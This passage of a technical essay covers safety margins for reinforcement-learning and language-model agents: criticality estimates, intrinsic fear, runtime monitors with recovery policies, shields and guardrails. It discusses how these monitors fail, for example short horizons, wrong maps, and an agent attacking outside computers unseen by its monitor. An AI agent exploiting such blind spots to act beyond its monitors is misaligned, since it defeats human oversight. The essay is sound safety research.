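$$c(t,n) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi'(t,n)}[R], \qquad R = \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, r_k$$

Here π is the agent's policy, and π′(t,n) is the same policy with random actions at the n steps from t onwards. The reward at step k is $r_k$, and the discount factor γ gives later rewards less weight. The policy resumes control after the random actions, so the measure includes its attempt to recover. In the corridor example, we assume that the robot loses one point for falling, has no other rewards and no discount, and stays where it is once its policy is back in control. Its true criticality in cell 3 is then 0 for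 one random action, 1/9 for two and 5/27 for three.

An agent with 18 actions has more than 100,000 possible sequences of four, so an exact average is usually out of reach. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, the longer paper that followed, estimates it by repeated simulation:

1. Run the policy up to time t and save the state of the simulator.
2. Let the policy continue for h steps and add up the discounted rewards.
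3. Go back to the saved state, take n random actions, let the policy play the rest of the h steps, and add up the rewards again.
4. Repeat step 3 with new random actions, and subtract the average from the result of step 2.

The repetitions stop when the average is within 0.2 units of reward of its true value with 95% confidence, with a minimum of ten repetitions. If the results have a standard deviation of 2 units, this takes about 385 repetitions for one moment and one value of n.

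The procedure assumes a deterministic simulator that can return to a saved state. If outcomes are partly random, step 2 needs repeating too. If the simulator is deterministic but can't save its state, it can replay the episode from the beginning. The method doesn't work if the simulator has neither property, which rules out most physical machines.

The horizon h follows from the discount factor γ. If random actions change the reward by the same average amount at every later step, cutting the discounted sum off after h steps misses a share $\gamma^h$ of it. Keeping that share to 1% or less with γ = 0.99 requires at least 459 steps. If a mistake's only consequence is a crash 600 steps later, the assumption fails and a 459-step simulation misses the crash. A longer horizon would include the crash, but discounting would reduce the loss to about 0.2% of its size.

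### From a cheap proxy to a margin

Simulating hundreds of futures takes too long for an agent that has to act immediately, so Grushin and colleagues look for a *proxy criticality*, a number that the agent can compute at once and that tends to rise and fall with true criticality. They calculate it from the outputs of the agent's own network. With A3C, one of the two learning algorithms they used, the network assigns a probability to each action, and the proxy is the difference between the largest and smallest log probabilities. With APE-X, the other algorithm, the network estimates the future reward of each action, and the proxy is the difference between the highest and lowest estimates. A large difference suggests that the choice of action matters.

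The proxy has no useful unit of its own, and it is sometimes wrong. To learn what its values mean, they ran 1,000 episodes for each agent and picked one moment from each episode. They picked half of these moments at random and the other half for having proxy values unlike those already collected, because high values are rare in ordinary play. At each moment, they recorded the proxy and estimated the true criticality for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random actions.

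After smoothing these data, they found for each proxy value p and each n the level $b(p,n)$ that true criticality exceeds with probability α. With α = 0.05, this is the 95th percentile. The designer also sets a tolerance ζ, the largest acceptable loss of reward. The estimated margin is then

$$s(p) = \max\{\, n : b(p,n') \le \zeta \ \text{ for every tested } n' \le n \,\}$$

The result is a table that an agent can consult at every step. A noisy proxy makes the margins smaller because the percentile has to cover the dangerous moments that share a proxy value with harmless ones. Collecting the data for four agents took about a week on one desktop computer.

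The table omits the numbers between the tested values of n, which normally makes the margin too cautious. But in one case the curve for 32 random actions lay below the curve for 16, so more errors appeared to do less harm. If three errors were worse than four, a table with entries only for two and four would give a margin that is too large. Grushin and colleagues also removed the 5% of samples with the highest proxy values because they were too sparse, so the table may have no entry for the moments that are most critical by the proxy.

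### Results on Pong and Beamrider

The experiments tested the method on two Atari games. In Pong, a simple form of table tennis, both agents won by an average of 20 to 21 points out of a possible 21. In Beamrider, a shooting game, the agents scored about 7,000 points per episode, which indicates intermediate skill.

To check the percentiles, *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* computed them from 800 of the 1,000 moments, less the excluded 5%, and tested them on the other 200. The true criticality should stay below the 95th percentile 95% of the time, and it did so in 93% to 100% of the test moments, depending on the game, the agent and n. These rates are averages over common and rare situations. Where samples are sparse, the paper roughly estimates that the error could be 8 to 10 percentage points, so a nominal 95% could be as low as 85%.

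In Beamrider, they also recorded the margin shortly before the agent's ship was destroyed:

| Tolerated loss ζ | Agent | 4 steps before | 2 steps before | 1 step before | Average over all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | APE-X | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | A3C | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 3.09 |
| 1.0 | APE-X | 4.50 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 4.72 |
| 1.0 | A3C | 3.42 | 4.00 | 2.48 | 9.20 |

For the A3C agent, the margin was well below average four steps before the loss. For the APE-X agent, it was still about average at that point and fell only in the last two steps.

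The best-known result is that in 47% of the A3C agent's losses and 22% of the APE-X agent's, the proxy at the step just before destruction was among the highest 5% of all values, which corresponds to the lowest 5% of safety margins. Alarms at random moments would have caught about 5% of losses, so the proxy helps predict when an agent is about to fail.

Grushin and colleagues conclude that a person who supervises only 5% of decisions could prevent about half of the A3C agent's losses. The experiment doesn't test this, because no person took part, and they list a user study as future work. At normal playing speed, the last four steps before a loss take well under a second, and the ship may already have been beyond saving when the alarm would have sounded. The supervisor would also need to know a better action than the agent does. In an episode of 2,000 steps, 5% is 100 alarms, most of them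 not followed by a loss, while more than half of the losses would come without any alarm. The finding better supports the other use they propose, which is showing an analyst where to look in a long recording after a failure.

True criticality measures how much worse random actions are than the policy, so it can be 0 even when failure is imminent. A robot in cell 1 falls whatever it does, so its true criticality is 0 for every n and its margin is infinite. The same happens when the policy is about to make a fatal mistake, because random actions are then no worse. The alarms in Beamrider worked despite this because the network had learned from similar situations that the choice of action mattered. A designer who relies on true criticality still needs a separate check that the policy is doing well.

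### Random errors and worst-case errors

Using the worst actions would be safer than using random ones, but random actions don't depend on what the agent believes. To find the worst sequence, a planner has to search every sequence or trust the agent's own ranking of actions. Grushin and colleagues reject that ranking because an agent can be unaware of its own failings, and the action it considers worst may be harmless.

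But few planners err at random. If the robot's controls are reversed, it moves left, toward the drop, whenever it tries to move away. From cell 3 it is certain to reach cell 1 in two actions, while the random model gives a chance of 1/9. A language model that has misread its instructions also errs systematically. For systematic errors, the random margin can be too large by any amount.

An average also obscures rare, short routes to disaster. Suppose that in one state 50 of 100 actions lose two points each, and in another state only one of 100 actions loses any points, but it loses 100. With one random action, the true criticality is one point in both states. A designer who tolerates an average loss of one point would treat them alike, although only the second state contains a catastrophe.

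The simulation may not even find that catastrophe. If the other 99 actions leave the score unchanged, ten trials have a 90% chance of all missing the fatal one. The scores then don't vary, so the stopping rule is met and the estimated criticality is 0.

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, study rare failures in a simpler setting, counting how many responses a language model gives to one prompt before the first unsafe one. If one response in a million is unsafe, ten samples will almost never include one, so seeing no failures is weak evidence of safety. They adapt methods that medical statisticians use for a similar problem, when a trial ends while most patients are still alive, to calculate a lower bound for each prompt. For a chosen share of new prompts, such as 90%, the first unsafe response comes no earlier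 than the bound.

To get this guarantee, they first train a model to predict the count. On a separate set of prompts, they measure how often the prediction was too optimistic, giving extra weight to prompts for which long sampling was unlikely, and then lower the predictions until the error rate is acceptable. The guarantee holds even if the responses depend on one another, but new prompts must come from the same source as the old ones, and an automatic judge must recognise unsafe responses. It also holds only on average over prompts, so the 10% that fail early may include the worst ones.

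### Restarting an agent with its own errors

A simulation can use the agent's own mistakes in place of random ones. Shen, Tang and colleagues (*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, 2026) took failed runs of a coding agent, restored the situation after various steps, and let the same agent continue from each of them many times. The share of continuations that succeed estimates the agent's chance of still succeeding from that step. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs with automatic tests, and the main agent used the freely available language model Qwen3.6-27B.

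The *point of no return* in a run is the earliest step from which, with 95% confidence, the chance of success stays at or below 15%. Shen and colleagues found one in each of the 47 failed runs they analysed. In 17 runs, a single step caused at least half of the total decline in the chance of success. In the other 30, the decline was more gradual. The largest drop typically came about a quarter of the way through the run. The action at that step was usually harmless in itself, such as reading a file, after which the agent settled on a wrong diagnosis. The point of no return came a median of six steps after the largest drop.

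People who read the transcript would probably look for the fault at a step other than the one where the chance of success fell most, and so do language models. Shen and colleagues asked four OpenAI models to mark the first mistake in each run. Only 7 of 188 answers named the step with the largest drop, and the chance of success didn't fall at all at about two thirds of the marked steps they tested. A predictor trained on such labels would learn to recognise steps that look like mistakes, which are often not the steps where the agent lost its margin.

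The measurement requires many restarts, 331 per run on average, and about a quarter of the runs could not be restored exactly. The location of the largest drop is also uncertain, because simulated repetitions of the full procedure found it in only 28% of cases. The point of no return is specific to this agent and its limit of 100 steps. A better agent might still succeed from there, so the state may not be strictly unrecoverable. Failing to fix a bug is also milder than reaching a hazardous state.

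Some proxies for language-model agents also take less compute, but they don't all measure the same thing. *CARL* (2025), a training method, treats a step as critical if the agent spreads its probability over several plausible actions, and reports that this spread is a good substitute for sampling outcomes. The A3C proxy rises when the agent strongly prefers some actions to others, so an agent that is confident and right at a dangerous moment would score high on it and low on CARL's measure. This difference makes sense because CARL is meant to find steps where more training would help, while Grushin and colleagues want to find those where an error would be harmful. *Critical-State RL* (2026) is also designed for training, and counts a step as critical only if the value of the best action exceeds the average value of the agent's actions by a minimum amount. Unlike true criticality, that gap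 is large when the agent's own policy is about to make a mistake.

### Intrinsic fear

Without a simulator that can be reset at will, a learner can still use its past failures. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) addresses a defect in deep Q-networks (DQNs), which learn to estimate the future reward of each action. Once a DQN has learned to avoid a catastrophe, catastrophes become rare in its training data. The network gradually forgets them, its policy drifts back toward them, and it has to fail again to relearn how to avoid them. A large penalty for failing doesn't help once the failures have dropped out of the data.

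Their remedy is a second network, the *fear model*, which estimates the probability that a catastrophe lies within a set number of steps, the *fear radius*. Whenever the agent fails, the states within that radius before the failure go into a store of dangerous states, and the earlier states of the episode go into a store of safe ones. The fear model trains on equal numbers from both stores and never discards the dangerous states. The DQN then learns towards the target

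$$y = r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda\, F(s')$$

where $r$ is the reward, $Q(s',a')$ the estimated future reward of action $a'$ in the next state $s'$, $F(s')$ the output of the fear model, and λ a *fear factor* that sets the size of the penalty. In the experiments, λ rises gradually from zero.

A penalty could make the agent too cautious to do its job. Lipton and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an optimal policy visits the danger zone with probability at most ε, the best policy under a perfect fear model loses at most λε in average reward. With the λ of 40 that they used in one test, this limit is informative only if ε is below 2.5%, because no policy can lose more than 1. Another theorem covers imperfect fear models, whose errors reduce reward less as the number of samples grows, but neither theorem limits the number of catastrophes.

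They compared the method with ordinary DQNs in five environments:

- In *Adventure Seeker*, a player earns more reward higher up a hill but falls off if it goes too far. The DQN learned to stay on the hill and later collapsed into always moving uphill. With a fear radius of 5, all the agents with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs.
- In Cart-Pole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. A fear radius of 5 worked in some runs and failed in others, so Lipton and colleagues raised it to 20, and the method then did far better than the DQN.
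- In the Atari games Seaquest, Asteroids and Freeway, where each lost life counted as a catastrophe, the new agents earned more reward. They lost fewer lives in Asteroids, but about as many as the DQN in Seaquest, perhaps because risky play paid off.

In the bad Cart-Pole runs, the fear model signalled danger only in the last five moves, when the pole was already certain to fall. The radius therefore has to extend past the unrecoverable states to the last ones where a different action would help. In the corridor, a radius of one step would mark only cell 1. Designers who don't know how deep the unrecoverable region is have to find a suitable radius by trial and error, and each trial causes more failures.

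The labels also depend on how the agent behaved at the time. A safe state can be labelled dangerous because the agent made a mistake soon after visiting it, and the label remains after the agent improves because the store never discards anything. The main limitation is that the fear model needs failures to learn from, which are acceptable in a game but not in a hospital or on a motorway.

Later work used the prediction differently. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) argue that severe penalties early in training can make an agent overestimate every risk. In a small grid world with water around an island, a DQN learned to move back and forth between two or three cells near its start and rarely reached the goal. When they gave it each cell's distance from the water, it explored more and solved the task. Their method learns this kind of information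 from all of the agent's experience, as a probability for each number of steps until the next failure. The policy receives these probabilities as an extra input, without an added penalty. In simulated tasks such as handling a pen and driving in traffic, they report fewer failures during learning and faster progress than with the same algorithms alone. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) uses a learned score whose sign indicates whether the system is expected to remain safe for a fixed number of steps.

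### Records without a simulator

Sometimes experiments are not allowed. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) used only the records of intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They defined a *dead-end*, the medical counterpart of an inevitable collision state, as a state from which the patient will die whatever the treatment.

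One network learned from a reward of −1 for death and another from a reward of +1 for recovery. With no discount, the exact value of a treatment in the first problem is minus the lowest probability of death that any later treatment could achieve. A state is a dead-end exactly when this value is −1 for every treatment. The values also limit how often a policy should choose a risky treatment. For example, if a treatment leads to death or a dead-end with a probability of 80%, the policy should choose it at most 20% of the time. By this analysis, 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced their chances of survival, and the networks detected serious deterioration four to eight hours before the recorded interventions.

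Nobody could check the estimates behind these figures by trying the alternative treatment. Doctors tend to give stronger treatments to sicker patients, so a treatment can look harmful because of who received it. Fatemi and colleagues also note that such networks tend to overestimate values and therefore miss dead-ends more often than they raise false alarms.

Records of past failures can also mislead when they mix tasks of different difficulty, as Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) found for language-model agents in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*. Researchers usually score a failure predictor by the probability that it ranks a failed run as riskier than a successful one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Published predictors often reach 0.85 to 0.94, but almost all of these comparisons are between runs of different tasks, so a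 predictor can do well by recognising hard tasks. A predictor given only each task's failure rate, and no information about the run, scored up to 0.945.

Predictors that looked at the early part of a run scored only 0.50 to 0.55 when comparing runs of the same task by the same agent. They did better later in the run and with weaker agents. In simulations with a fixed computing budget, stopping a run early became worthwhile only at a score of about 0.84 to 0.93. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by training partly on pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task. It also sets in advance the share of successful runs that may trigger a false alarm.

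## Enforcing a margin while the system runs

A margin calculated in advance protects people only if some part of the running system acts on it. The usual design adds a *monitor* and a *recovery policy* to the planner. The monitor is a program that checks the planner's actions before or shortly after they take effect. The recovery policy is a policy whose only task is to return the system to a state known to be safe.

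### The monitor-and-recover loop

In its simplest form, the loop has four steps for every decision:

1. The planner proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts every state that could result and looks up its action margin.
3. If the smallest of these margins is at least n, the action goes through.
4. Otherwise the monitor changes the action just enough to meet the condition, or lets the recovery policy choose instead.

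Suppose the robot in the corridor must keep an action margin of at least 1, so it has to stay in cells 3 to 6. The robot is in cell 4, and the planner proposes moving left. The monitor allows this because cell 3 has a margin of 1. The planner then proposes moving left again, which would take the robot to cell 2, where the margin is 0. The monitor blocks this action, and the recovery policy moves the robot right.

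The guarantee depends on the map, the monitor and the recovery policy, all of which engineers can try to keep simple. It doesn't depend on the planner, which may be a huge neural network that nobody can verify.

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001, is based on this division of labour. It switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one, so that the system gains the features of the first while keeping the safety of the second (Crenshaw, 2008). A simple, reliable core that keeps the critical functions working matters more than building several different versions of the software. Sha was responding to a common view that extra versions make software more reliable, but splitting the effort among them can make a system more or less reliable, depending on its architecture, as Foo reports in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a slide summary of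 Sha's paper.

Sorting a list is a small example. A fast but untested program sorts the list, and a checker confirms that the result is in order and contains the same items. If the check fails, a slow but provably correct program sorts the list again. The checker can wait for the finished result because a badly sorted list does no harm until somebody uses it. A car's monitor has to switch controllers earlier, while the backup can still keep the car on the road.

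A state counts as recoverable if *some* policy can avoid the hazards from there, but the installed recovery policy may not be able to. For example, if it doesn't use the car's full braking force, the car needs more road to stop. The engineer therefore has to calculate the recoverable states for the installed policy, which usually gives a smaller set.

### How large n has to be

If the monitor checks every action before it takes effect, sees the true state and can always block in time, n can be 0, and the monitor only has to keep the system recoverable. Most monitors are slower, so n has to cover the decisions that can go wrong before the monitor intervenes.

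Suppose the monitor checks the current state every 5 decisions, and cutting off the planner takes 3 more. A fault may begin right after a check, so 5 arbitrary actions can happen before the next one and another 3 before the recovery policy has control. The margin at each check must therefore be at least 8. If it is, it will be at least 3 at the next check and at least 0 when the recovery policy takes over. In general, with $k$ decisions between checks, $d$ decisions to take over and sensor readings that are $m$ decisions old,

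$$n = k + d + m$$

The car from the earlier example travels at 20 metres per second, may accelerate by mistake, and makes ten decisions a second.

| Decisions between checks | Decisions to take over | n | Distance to the obstacle required at a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 43 metres |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 53 metres |
| 5 | 3 | 8 | 67 metres |
| 5 | 20 (a person who needs 2 seconds) | 25 | 135 metres |

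Checking more often reduces the required margin by 14 metres here, while replacing the automatic takeover with a person adds 68 metres. Human delay is a bigger problem with software agents, because people take seconds to react however fast the agent is. If an agent issues 50 commands a second and its supervisor needs ten seconds to stop it, 500 commands can go wrong in that time.

In some systems, no state has a large enough margin to allow for such delays. The largest action margin in the seven-cell corridor is 4, in cell 6, so every cell falls short if the monitor requires a margin of 8. The engineer would have to extend the corridor to at least cell 10, speed up the monitor or block the way to the drop.

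The designer also has to decide when the planner gets control back. If it does so as soon as the margin reaches n, it may make the same bad proposal again, and the system may switch back and forth at the boundary. A common remedy is to require a somewhat larger margin for returning control than for taking it away.

### The price of a larger margin

A larger n rules out more states, including some that the system needs. For example, if the corridor robot has to fetch a parcel from cell 3, a monitor with n = 1 allows it, but a monitor with n = 2 does not. In other cases the task is still possible but takes longer. Samuel and colleagues, for instance, sent a wheeled robot through a wide passage instead of a shorter, narrow one.

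False alarms can create new dangers. A monitor that runs ten checks a second and wrongly raises an alarm in one check out of 1,000 does so every 100 seconds on average. If each alarm makes a car brake hard, the braking endangers the cars behind. The recovery policy's actions therefore need as much scrutiny as the planner's, and stopping should be the default only where it is safe.

### Correcting an action instead of replacing it

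When actions vary continuously, the monitor can often adjust the proposed action slightly. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) adds a *safety layer* to the output of a learning agent to make this correction. The layer is intended for systems such as data-centre cooling, where a temperature or pressure must stay below a limit even while the agent is learning.

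Let $q(s)$ be the quantity to limit and $C$ its limit. A small neural network estimates how strongly each part of the action $a$ affects $q$ in the present state, which gives a vector $w(s)$ and the prediction

$$q(s') \approx q(s) + w(s)^\top a$$

The safety layer then looks for the action closest to the proposed one that keeps the prediction at or below $C$. If at most one limit matters at a time, a single formula gives the answer:

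$$a^* = a - \max\Bigl\{0,\; \frac{q(s) + w(s)^\top a - C}{w(s)^\top w(s)}\Bigr\}\, w(s)$$

For example, a server room is at 24 °C with a limit of 25 °C, and each unit of cooling the agent removes warms the room by 2 degrees. The agent proposes removing one unit, which would warm the room to 26 °C. The formula cuts the reduction to half a unit, which warms the room to exactly 25 °C. The formula would not change a proposed reduction of a quarter of a unit.

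Dalal and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 episodes of random actions for each of four simulated tasks. In two tasks, a ball had to follow a target inside a bounded region, and in the other two, a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the walls. They counted no violations in ten training runs per task with the safety layer. The usual alternative, a penalty for coming near the boundary, led to many violations at all six penalty distances they tried. The spaceship agents learned their tasks only with the safety layer, because without it they kept hitting walls and starting again.

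This record needs two qualifications. The network was trained on random episodes that ended whenever the agent crossed a limit, so collecting the training data could itself cause violations. On real equipment, Dalal and colleagues expect a cautious backup controller to take over at that point, so their layer would reduce how often the backup is needed. The layer also predicts only one step ahead, so to allow for momentum they moved the limits inwards by hand, by a tenth of the region's width for the ball and a twentieth of the corridor's width for the spaceship.

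That was enough for slow objects with strong engines. A car at 20 metres per second covers 2 metres per decision, so a one-step prediction would first show a collision about 2 metres from the obstacle, but the car needs 40 metres to stop. The designer would have to move the limit inwards by the full stopping distance, which means calculating the unrecoverable states after all. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) instead uses a score that covers a fixed number of future steps.

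### Shields that search a few steps ahead

A *shield* is a monitor that removes unsafe actions from the planner's choices. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) traces the classical version to work on games between a system and its environment. In this version, the shield is the "maximally permissive" winning strategy, which allows every action that keeps the state recoverable and blocks all others. With perfect information and no delay, the shield only has to check the current state.

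Calculating that strategy requires a full model of the transitions. Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues had no such model for Atari games in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021), but they could run the emulator forward from any situation. Their shield simulates sequences of H actions and blocks an action if every sequence that starts with it enters a hazardous state. The agent then takes the remaining action it ranks highest.

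They first tested seven trained agents without a shield. They wrote 43 safety requirements for about 30 games, such as not losing a life, and ran each agent from 30 starting positions in each game. The agent always met the requirement in only 72 of the 301 combinations of agent and requirement. Twenty-four of the requirements were not reliably met by any agent, including an easy one in the shooting game Assault, where the player only has to stop firing before the gun overheats.

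Giacobbe and colleagues then added a shield with H = 5 to two of the agents without retraining them. Both agents now met every requirement the researchers had classed as shallow, meaning that any violation results from actions within the last ten frames. But one agent violated 26 of the 43 requirements from every starting position, and the other violated 21, both with and without the shield.

Many of these failures probably begin before the shield can detect them. In the game Bowling, the player releases the ball hundreds of frames before it misses all the pins. By the time the miss is five steps away, every available action leads to it. The shield then allows any action, which can't make this violation more certain, but some actions might do less damage than others.

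The corridor shows the same flaw. A shield with H = 1 lets the robot move from cell 2 to cell 1 because cell 1 isn't the drop. With H = 2, the shield searches one step further and blocks the move. A short search, like any calculation over a limited number of steps, treats some unrecoverable states as recoverable. The search is reliable only if it extends past the deepest part of the unrecoverable region.

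A shield for a fast machine may need to look many steps ahead. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that needs 40 metres to stop is already certain to hit an obstacle 39 metres away, but even with full braking the collision is about 34 decisions away. A shield that looks only five steps ahead would intervene only within about 10 metres of the obstacle. Searching 34 steps ahead, with three actions per step, involves up to 17 million billion sequences.

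Atari games have 18 actions, so there are about 1.9 million possible five-step sequences. The shield usually avoids searching them all by testing the agent's own choice first and searching further only if that choice leads to an unsafe state. But in the worst case, the amount of computation still grows exponentially with H.

A learned estimate can replace the later part of the search. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) uses a learned model of the game to predict a limited number of steps, and a *safety critic*, a network that estimates the cost of the steps after that. If the shield detects a violation, a separate backup policy trained to minimise expected costs takes over. The shield can therefore cover more steps, but its guarantee for the first H steps is only approximate, because it relies on the learned model instead of the real emulator.

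### Margins from camera images

For many hazards, nobody can write down the distance function used to compute the safety value. For example, a household robot should not spill an open bag, but no simple formula gives the distance to a spill, and the camera can't see inside the bag. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) use neural networks to approximate the distance function and to infer what the camera can't see.

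The first is a *world model*, a network that compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, called a *latent state*, and predicts how an action would change it. The second is a classifier that learns from labelled images which latent states show a failure. Its output replaces the distance to the hazard. The method then learns the safety value by trying out actions inside the world model, so the robot doesn't need to cause further accidents. At run time, the monitor predicts the latent state one step ahead. If the predicted state's safety value is above a threshold, the robot carries out the proposed action, and otherwise the recovery policy takes over. The threshold would be 0 if everything were exact, but it is set to 0.3 or 0.4 to allow for errors.

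The first test used a simulated car that has to avoid a single obstacle, because an exact answer was available for comparison. The world model learned from 2,000 sequences of random driving. The resulting monitor wrongly labelled 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. The recovery policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of the 250 starting states where a perfect driver could do so. A version that knew the car's true position avoided it from 246.

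Next, a simulated robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. Touching and tilting the red blocks was allowed. In one sequence, the monitor recognised the state as doomed when the blocks began to tip, 14 steps before they lay flat. Over 50 attempts, the results were:

| Method | Lifted the block safely | Toppled a red block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
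| No monitor | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Monitor with safety value | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Risk estimate, looser limit | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk estimate, stricter limit | 8% | 22% | 70% |

The last two rows come from an older method, which blocks actions whose estimated risk of failure exceeds a limit. When Nakamura and colleagues lowered that limit from 0.1 to 0.05, the share of accidents fell by only six percentage points, and the robot left most of its tasks unfinished. A bad monitor can evidently keep a robot from finishing its tasks without making it safe.

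The last test used a real robot arm and an open bag of Skittles sweets. The training data were 1,300 recorded sequences: 1,000 of random movements, 150 in which the arm picked up the bag without spilling and 150 in which it spilled. A policy deliberately trained to lift the bag from the wrong end spilled sweets in 11 of 15 attempts. With the monitor, it spilled sweets in 4, and in 3 of those it lost a single sweet. A good policy lost one sweet in 15 attempts, with or without the monitor.

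The monitor's training data contained only red Skittles bags on a wooden table. It still prevented spills with green and purple bags, and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with bags of M&M's, which are stiffer. In one case it began to intervene before the spill but couldn't prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image network recognised the new bags as similar objects, but the part that predicts movement had no training data on how they behave. If so, a monitor can misjudge the safety margin even in a situation it recognises.

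Gaps in the training data can also make a monitor too cautious. When the simulated car's world model was trained on data without right turns, the monitor treated a state as doomed if only a right turn could save the car. A monitor that isn't cautious enough is more dangerous, so the training data have to include failures. If the data contain no spills, for example, the world model can't predict a spill and the monitor won't prevent one.

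### Margins for language models

Safety software for language models, often called a *guardrail*, usually classifies a request or response as harmful and blocks it. Two papers replace this classification with a safety value. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) defines the hazard by the effects of a model's actions in the world, while *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) defines it by the text itself.

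| System | State | Action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving agent | encoded text describing the car's surroundings | the letter for a steering choice | hitting an obstacle or leaving the road |
| Shopping agent | encoded text of the web page | a command that changes the cart | a total above the budget at checkout |
| Text generator | the model's internal representation of the latest token | a small change to that representation | text that a classifier rates as offensive |

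Pandya and colleagues argue that refusing to act isn't always safe, since an agent that refuses to steer a moving car may cause an accident. Their guardrail therefore learns both a monitor and a recovery policy, trained together by reinforcement learning in a simulator. They built it from Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta. The simulated car has to pass two obstacles at a constant speed, so the guardrail can't just stop it.

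When the guardrail drove on its own, it reached the goal safely in 77% of runs. A version given the exact position managed 85%, while GPT-5 with minimal reasoning managed 40% and GPT-4o 32%, both without special training. These comparisons date from 2025, and newer models may do better. The more lasting finding is that the monitor overestimated the margin its recovery policy provided. It correctly approved 99% of the actions from which the policy could still save the car, but flagged only 56% of those from which it could not.

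The shopping agent could remove at most five items from a cart before checkout and had to get the total below $50. Its margin was the budget minus the total. An agent that removes cheap items first may run out of moves, so the cart can become unrecoverable before the deadline. The guardrail succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for the same small model without the training. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, and eight carts are too few to conclude much more.

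In another driving test, Pandya and colleagues applied the guardrail to other language models driving the cars, and it raised the success rate of all of them. They also tried a monitor trained only to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. Stopping the simulation at this monitor's first alarm led to the fewest crashes, but the cars didn't reach the goal any more often, and a real car can't freeze in the middle of the road. Adding a good recovery policy hardly helped, because the alarms came when the crash was already unavoidable.

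The guardrail can also act through a person. In a simulation, a second language model played a driver who received written advice. This driver crashed or left the road in 55% of runs with no monitor and in 25% with advice at the critical moments. For a driver told to heed only urgent warnings, the rate fell less, from 68% to 57%. The guardrail's instructions included the correct steering choice, so these results are better evidence that it can persuade a driver than that it can find a safe action. It also intervened in 62% of steps for the first driver and 72% for the second, more often than most real drivers would tolerate.

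Karnik and Bansal treat a language model's response as a path through the model's internal representations, with one state per token. A classifier trained on about 58 million tweets estimates how offensive the text is, and a response counts as a failure if the estimate reaches 50%. Their network predicts the worst point the response will reach if nobody intervenes, whereas the safety value assumes the best possible policy. An alarm therefore means that the model is heading for offensive text that could still be avoided.

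For Llama2-7b, a model from 2023, the monitor recognised 98% of the offensive responses and 75% of the harmless ones. Karnik and Bansal report that the average warning came 7 to 10 tokens before the harmful text. That is enough time for a program to intervene, but not for a person. False alarms are a problem because most responses are harmless. About 14% of this model's responses to one set of test prompts were offensive. If the same detection rates hold for those prompts, 1,000 responses would produce about 139 correct alarms and 215 false ones.

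After an alarm, the method tries small random changes to the internal representation and keeps the one with the best predicted value. Across five models, it made 54% to 85% of the offensive responses acceptable. The steered text was often less relevant to the prompt. For example, when prompted to continue a sentence about how the reader would feel, one model generated text inviting the reader to imagine being "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm".

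The experiment used the same classifier to define the hazard, train the monitor and score the results, so it can't show whether people would find the new responses acceptable. The classifier also measures only offensiveness, so polite instructions for making a poison could get a perfect score. Pandya and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring outcomes, but they need a simulator that reports those outcomes reliably. One can build such a simulator for a shopping cart, but it is much harder to build one for an agent that sends emails or changes a company's software.

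### When the map is wrong

All these monitors calculate the margin from a map, meaning their representation of the state, transitions and hazards. Increasing n protects against more wrong actions by the planner, but it may not protect against errors in the map. Suppose someone cuts a hole in the floor of cell 6 and nobody updates the robot's map. Cell 6 still has the largest calculated margin, so a cautious monitor keeps sending the robot towards the hole.

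Errors of known size are easier to handle. If the position sensor may be wrong by one cell, the monitor can assume the worst position that fits the reading, which reduces the margin in the corridor by one unit. Pandya and colleagues note that the same principle applies to text. A description may fit several real situations, and a strict monitor would require all of them to be safe. Their own guardrail uses a single best estimate instead.

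A monitor can also compare its predictions with what happens. If the robot was supposed to move right but the sensor shows that it moved left, the list of transitions may be wrong, and the monitor can require a larger margin from then on. This method catches an error only after it has had some effect, so the margin must be large enough to keep the robot safe when the first prediction fails. It doesn't reveal a hazard that is missing from the list, because every prediction may be correct until the robot reaches the hole.

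The system's boundary can be wrong as well. Suppose engineers test a software agent in what they believe is an isolated network, but a configuration mistake connects it to the internet. The monitor's map contains no outside computers, so an attack on one of them doesn't appear as a hazard. The calculated margin stays the same while the agent does real damage, and a slower agent or more frequent checks wouldn't change that. Someone has to test the isolation by a method that doesn't rely on the same configuration.

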